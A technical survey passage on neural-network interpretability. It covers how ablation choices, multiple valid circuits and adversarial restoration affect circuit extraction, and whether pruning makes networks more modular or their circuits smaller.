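A score of 100% means that the preference is equally strong in both. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the nodes, gave much higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
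- Ablating at every word, instead of leaving the circuit's nodes intact at the words where it uses them, also gave lower scores.

One test ablated connections and distinguished between words, which best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether the circuit's preference is divided by the full model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many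 individual prompts.

Some choices in an ablation test have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections. Other choices change what the circuit must compute. Zero ablation removes all of a node's information, so the circuit must include the parts of the model that determine that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that determine which name it is. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the correct circuit.

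Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, using tiny Transformers whose weights came from a known program instead of training. One model computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same in every text of a given length. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under this method the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the activation with one from another text of the same length changes nothing, so under that method the connection can be left out. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automated methods recovered it perfectly, so circuit searches can work, at least in models this simple.

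The choice of ablation also affects how far Drori's findings apply to the original circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, but Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits. One commenter had generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Drori later acknowledged that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. His four results show what this kind of search can produce, but not how often similar results occurred in the circuits of Gao and colleagues.

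*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's activation with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's loss. This produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods did. A circuit may therefore be smaller because a different replacement value was used, not because the model is simpler.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In that network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

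They then tried to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as "and" and "or", by assigning each unit a gate consistent with its activations. This allowed about 536 readings per circuit on average, and some 45,500 in total. They also tried starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

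The total exaggerates the variety, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. But many of the readings differ on which steps the network takes. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, perhaps because each gate then had less spare capacity.

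Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the sparsest circuit could not single out one explanation, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

They acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative of large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. That argument doesn't apply to Drori's two-name circuits, because the wrong rule makes wrong predictions when both names have the same gender.

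### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Ordinary ablation removes everything outside a circuit at once, which can hide nodes that matter. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search can leave them out of the circuit, although the full model depends on each. In a large model, a search can look for whole groups of removals whose effects cancel or combine to produce the target output.

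Another commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems with a different method, suggested a stricter test. The task loss should stay low no matter which nodes outside the circuit are restored. Ordinary ablation tests only the case in which none are restored. In the example, an adversary would restore the node that subtracts 5 but not the one that adds 5, and the circuit would fail.

There are too many selections to try them all, so the adversary uses gradient ascent to search for one that maximizes the loss. The commenter added that this removes the need to fix the divisors in layer normalization. A circuit that has to work with many other nodes active can't depend on an unusually small residual stream.

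Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a dense model with 67 million weights. They had split its weight matrices into thousands of simple parts, and looked for the parts that make it predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. An ordinary search found a circuit of 6 parts, and a search against an adversary found one of 150:

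| Parts outside the circuit | 6 parts | 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 89.5% | 100% |
| Partly restored at random | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Partly restored by an adversary | Under 0.05% | 44.3% |

The small circuit is more confident than the full model, a sign that it may not reflect the model's own computation. A search that rewards correct answers does not necessarily preserve the model's uncertainty.

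But the six parts do reflect some of the model's own computation. They form two pathways, one that carries the information that a princess is female and one that responds to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. Almost the same parts form the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. The small circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". It omits the suppression of other continuations, so it explains fairly well what favours "her" but explains poorly how the model arrives at 58.6%.

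Braun and colleagues think the problem probably affects much of the research on finding subnetworks for particular tasks. Their test doesn't measure how badly it affects sparse models, where each node has fewer connections through which removed nodes could interfere.

It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. An adversary with enough freedom can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group restricted it to one selection per batch of examples. Braun and colleagues' full set of parts withstood about 20 steps of adversarial optimization reasonably well, but not 160. They don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable.

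### Extraction and sparse training

Drori criticizes only the method for extracting circuits. His results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea, because a model can be easier to understand even if a particular extraction method misrepresents it. Work on single weights, such as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, avoids this method by testing weights across the whole range of training text.

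However, the main evidence that sparse models are easier to understand is the size of their circuits, which depends on the search used to find them. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

He tried one simple measure, ranking nodes by how much ablating each one alone raised the task loss and counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning, and he suspects that they only keep the model's activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could omit them and still explain how the model chooses a pronoun, and requiring them would make circuits larger without making them more informative.

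## Circuits and modularity in pruned networks

Training a language model with sparse weights takes far more computation than training an equally capable dense one, while pruning a trained model takes very little. If pruning also produced small circuits, anyone with a dense model could easily make it more understandable. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in how a pruned network's connections are grouped and in how many nodes it needs to produce an output.

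### Dividing a network into groups

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked how well a network's units divide into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. They hoped such a division would let people study a network one group at a time.

They treated the network as a graph, in which each unit is a point and each nonzero weight is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The score for a division is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

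n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of the lines leaving group *i*) / (total strength of the lines at each unit in group *i*).

Suppose that inputs A and B both feed units 1 and 2. The weights from A to 1 and from B to 2 are 0.9, and the other two weights are 0.1. If A is grouped with 1 and B with 2, each group has a total strength of 2.0, of which 0.2, or 10%, leaves the group. The n-cut is the sum of the two groups' shares, 0.2. Grouping A with 2 and B with 1 gives an n-cut of 1.8. Pruning the two weak connections would reduce the n-cut of the first grouping to zero.

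A large network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method gives each unit a position calculated from its connections, so that strongly connected units tend to lie close together. It then groups units by position, in this case into 12 groups. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that goes to units outside it.

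Sparse graphs are easier to cut than dense ones, so a sparse network can have a low n-cut even if training hasn't organized it. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of the network by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves sparsity and weight sizes, and divided the copies in the same way. If a network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the arrangement of its weights is probably responsible.

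They trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and then pruned them gradually to 90% sparsity:

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, after pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected with dropout, after pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
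| Convolutional, before pruning | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Convolutional, after pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of both kinds of network. In the convolutional network, however, the shuffled copies became even easier to divide, so sparsity alone would account for the drop. The fully connected networks had only slightly more structure than their shuffled copies. After pruning without dropout, an average of 74% of a group's connection strength left the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

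The extra structure seems to come from learning. When the labels were random and the network could not learn them, the pruned network was no easier to divide than its shuffled copies. When the network had few enough random images to memorize them all, it was easier to divide than every copy in all ten runs. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the surviving weights, leaving the zeros in place. These copies were easier to divide than fully shuffled ones but harder than the trained network, so both the mask and the sizes of the remaining weights contributed.

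Larger networks gave mixed results. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was more modular than all its shuffled copies when it was trained with both dropout and pruning, but never with pruning alone. Six unpruned ImageNet classifiers were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, so a network doesn't have to be sparse to be modular.

It is less clear whether the groups do different jobs. In one test, each image showed two digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. A network could usefully process the two halves separately, and the pruned networks' n-cut was 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies. The gap was only 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the two gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. Networks trained on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, reading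 digits and counting lines, were also no easier to divide than networks that only counted lines.

### A vision transformer before and after pruning

The n-cut depends only on weights, so it can't show whether a network's decisions have become simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) mentions a study in which convolutional networks trained to divide easily into groups had smaller circuits, but the groups were no more specialized for particular classes. Zhang measured the groups and the circuits in the same models, before and after pruning.

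The main model was DeiT-III, a Transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 83.7% accuracy. Zhang mostly pruned it with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. A weight of 0.5 whose input has a strength of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.2 whose input has a strength of 1 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the first weight before the second, whereas magnitude pruning would do the opposite.

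Pruned models usually need finetuning to recover their accuracy, and finetuning changes a model even without pruning. Frankle and Bau had not separated the two effects when they found that units' associated concepts changed after pruning. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy of the model the same finetuning. This control reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the model with 70% of its weights removed and 61.5% for the one with 90% removed. Zhang also used distillation, training versions of the pruned models to imitate the dense model's predictions instead of learning from labels.

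### Making the circuits comparable

A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about one class, such as whether a photograph shows an alligator, while every other node stays at its average activation. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes with a mask search similar to that of Gao and colleagues, but took several precautions against the problems Drori had found.

The search rewarded circuits for matching the model's decision rather than the correct label. A search based on labels could produce circuits that follow rules the model doesn't use, as Drori's search had for his nonsense task. When Zhang searched for circuits that assigned photographs of an unrelated class to the target class, the resulting circuits did so for 92.9% of new images, using 19% of the nodes.

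Zhang also kept the layer normalization divisor from falling below its value in the full model, which stopped normalization from amplifying the few nodes that remain in a circuit. The divisor could still rise above that value. Fixing it there, as Drori had done, made the search unstable and left nine circuits with no nodes.

Finally, Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

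κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose a heavily pruned model recognizes the class in only 30 of 100 images. A circuit that never predicts the class agrees with the model 70% of the time, but chance alone would produce the same agreement, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits to the smallest size that still reached that level. The dense model's alligator circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the lowest κ for that class was 0.68, so the dense circuit was trimmed from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

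### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Zhang measured modularity in much the same way as Filan and colleagues, by subtracting a model's n-cut from the average n-cut of its shuffled copies. A larger gap means that the weights divide more cleanly than chance would explain:

| Model | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of nodes | Difference from dense model, in percentage points | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense model |
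|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | – | – |
| 70% removed, distilled | 0.55 | 15.6% | +0.57 | 30 of 100 |
| 70% removed, finetuned on labels | 0.54 | 15.8% | +0.75 | 31 of 100 |
| 90% removed, distilled | 1.03 | 15.9% | +0.84 | 35 of 100 |
| 90% removed, finetuned on labels | 1.03 | 15.8% | +0.72 | 32 of 100 |

The modularity gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%, but the circuits became slightly larger. An average circuit had about 11,100 of the model's 74,160 nodes before pruning and 400 to 600 more afterward, and both sizes are too large for anyone to read. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes after pruning as before.

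Finetuning explains only part of the growth in circuit size. In a separate comparison, circuits in the control, which was finetuned but not pruned, were 0.24 points larger than in the original model. Circuits in the model pruned to 70% and finetuned in the same way were another 0.58 points larger. Magnitude pruning increased circuit size the most, by 2.12 points.

Counting weights instead of nodes gives a very different result. The dense model's circuits contained 22.8% of its weights. At 70% sparsity, the circuits contained 24.2% of the remaining weights, and at 90% they contained 24.9%. If the dense model had 100 weights, a circuit would contain 22.8 of them before pruning, 7.3 at 70% sparsity (24.2% of 30), and 2.5 at 90% (24.9% of 10). The circuits therefore have about three and nine times fewer weights after pruning, but only because pruning removed weights throughout the model, not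 because it concentrated the decision in a smaller share of the remaining weights.

The evidence that circuits did not shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grew. Pruned models are more fragile, so they may need larger circuits just to withstand the ablation. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models kept about half, and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none. When Zhang gave the removed nodes their activations from other images instead of their averages, the distilled model at 70% sparsity still had larger circuits than the dense model, but there was no clear difference at 90%.

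Other choices also affected the comparison. When the search received images grouped by class instead of in mixed order, the distilled 90%-sparse model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, rather than 1.5. When Zhang let layer normalization amplify the remaining nodes again, that model's circuits appeared 2.3 points smaller than the dense model's, but the margin of error included zero. None of the variations made pruned circuits reliably smaller than dense ones.

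### Putting the weights back

If a circuit contains what the model uses to recognize a class, pruning should harm that class mainly by removing weights inside the circuit. To test this, Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without finetuning. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights that connected two nodes in that class's circuit, on average about 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks. For comparison, Zhang restored the same number of weights from the circuits of other classes or from random sets of nodes.

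Accuracy on alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class after pruning with Wanda, and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the comparison sets undid at most 42%. In a stricter test, Zhang matched the restored weights inside and outside the circuit by layer and pruning score. With Wanda, restoring the weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage, and restoring those outside undid 8%.

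This is good evidence that the dense model's circuits contain weights that matter for each class, so the size comparison isn't between arbitrary sets of nodes. It doesn't show that a circuit works the same way as the full model, and Zhang did not repeat the test on the pruned models' circuits. Even two searches that used the same image order found circuits that were similar in size but shared only some of their nodes, so a circuit's size is more reliable than its list of nodes.

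### What finetuning changes by itself

The control was especially useful for units and attribution maps. Zhang scored how well the 50 most important units for each class distinguish that class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the maps, Zhang used a test like that of Suwal and colleagues, deleting pixels in the map's order of importance and averaging the model's confidence as they were removed. A lower average normally means a better map.

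| Measure | Dense | Finetuned without pruning | 70% removed and finetuned | 90% removed and finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well units separate a class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Confidence, pixels deleted in the map's order | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.084 |
| Confidence, pixels deleted in random order | 0.394 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.093 |

Pruning has no consistent effect on how specific units are. In a model pruned to 70% and finetuned, the specificity score fell from 0.853 to 0.791, but finetuning without pruning lowered it slightly more, to 0.773. In DeiT-B, an older model of the same family, the score fell further with pruning than with finetuning alone.

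The attribution maps seem to improve with pruning, but pruning also makes confidence fall faster when pixels are removed in random order. The map's advantage over a random order shrinks from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. Suwal and colleagues' most heavily pruned networks may therefore have done well in their test only because they were less robust to missing pixels.

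Zhang also trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. Their features separated classes slightly less well after finetuning, and even less well after pruning to 70%. However, the autoencoders reproduced the pruned models' activations less accurately, which may explain some of the decline.

### Limits of the evidence

Zhang's study is a preprint, and both of its models are DeiT image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The margins of error reflect differences between classes but not between repeated pruning or finetuning runs. Neither Zhang nor Filan and colleagues reset the surviving weights to earlier values, so none of the networks were winning tickets. It is still unknown whether a winning ticket has smaller circuits than the dense network it came from.

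Removing whole units may also affect circuits differently from removing individual weights. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing MLP neurons from a language model can invert a circuit, so that it pushes the model toward wrong answers instead of right ones. All the circuit's components may remain, and the model may predict ordinary text better than a model with less harmful damage. Checking whether the circuit has survived, or counting its nodes, would not reveal the inversion.

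### Why sparse training gave a different result

Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in dense ones with the same loss, whereas Zhang found no reduction at all. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Difference | Gao and colleagues | Zhang | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When weights become sparse | During training | After training | Indirect |
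| Width of the model | Increased in some models | Unchanged | Tested only in models trained with sparse weights |
| What the size counts | Edges | Nodes | Tested only in pruned models |
| Highest sparsity | About 99.9% | 90% | Untested in pruned models beyond 90% |
| Task | Choosing between two continuations of code | Recognizing one class in photographs | Untested |

Whether circuits are measured in edges or nodes could account for much of the difference. Suppose a circuit has 50 nodes that each connect to the same 50 others, which makes 2,500 edges. If 94% of those edges disappear, 150 remain, nearly 17 times fewer, but a reader still has 100 nodes to understand. Zhang's results show that this problem arises in practice, since the same pruned circuits are much smaller when measured in weights but slightly larger when measured in nodes. They don't show how much of the 16-fold reduction comes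 from having fewer connections per node.

Zhang prefers to count nodes because a reader has to interpret each one, but the reader also has to trace the connections between them, as the wiring diagrams of digit classifiers showed. A circuit with the same nodes and a ninth of the connections is easier to trace, though in Zhang's models even the smaller number of connections is probably in the millions. Some of Gao and colleagues' circuits are small by either count, such as a string-closing circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections, but they chose the circuits they interpreted manually because those circuits looked simple.

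Greater width can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' circuits also shrank when they made the weights sparser without widening the model. Widening helped too, perhaps because each neuron then has fewer connections, but both results are based on edge counts. Zhang kept the width fixed, so that work doesn't show whether pruning benefits from widening in the same way. Pruning a model that was widened before its original training would test this.

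The difference in timing is the most interesting explanation but has the least direct support. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organize its computation around few connections, while pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organized. Wanda and magnitude pruning also don't favor weights that serve only one class, so there is no particular reason to expect them to separate the classes. This explanation fits the results, but Zhang presents it as a hypothesis.

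Researchers can also get smaller circuits without training a model from scratch. Yan and colleagues rewrote a trained dense model's weights as sparse matrices, which, unlike pruning, adds new units. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate one behaviour of an existing model into a smaller circuit. The method repeatedly cuts the circuit, keeping each cut only if the behaviour and the model's general ability to predict text stay close to what they were. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 possible subsets, so researchers can test all of them, which would be impossible with 400 edges. These methods support the idea that removing weights is not enough to produce small circuits, and that a model needs some pressure toward them or new units to build them from. But neither method was tested against pruning in Zhang's models.

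Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. If this model's circuits had fewer nodes than the pruned model's under the same search and at the same accuracy, that would directly support the timing explanation. Comparing the number of nodes in circuits from Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense language models would also help. They have published the sparse models' circuits, but the comparison would also need circuits from the dense models.
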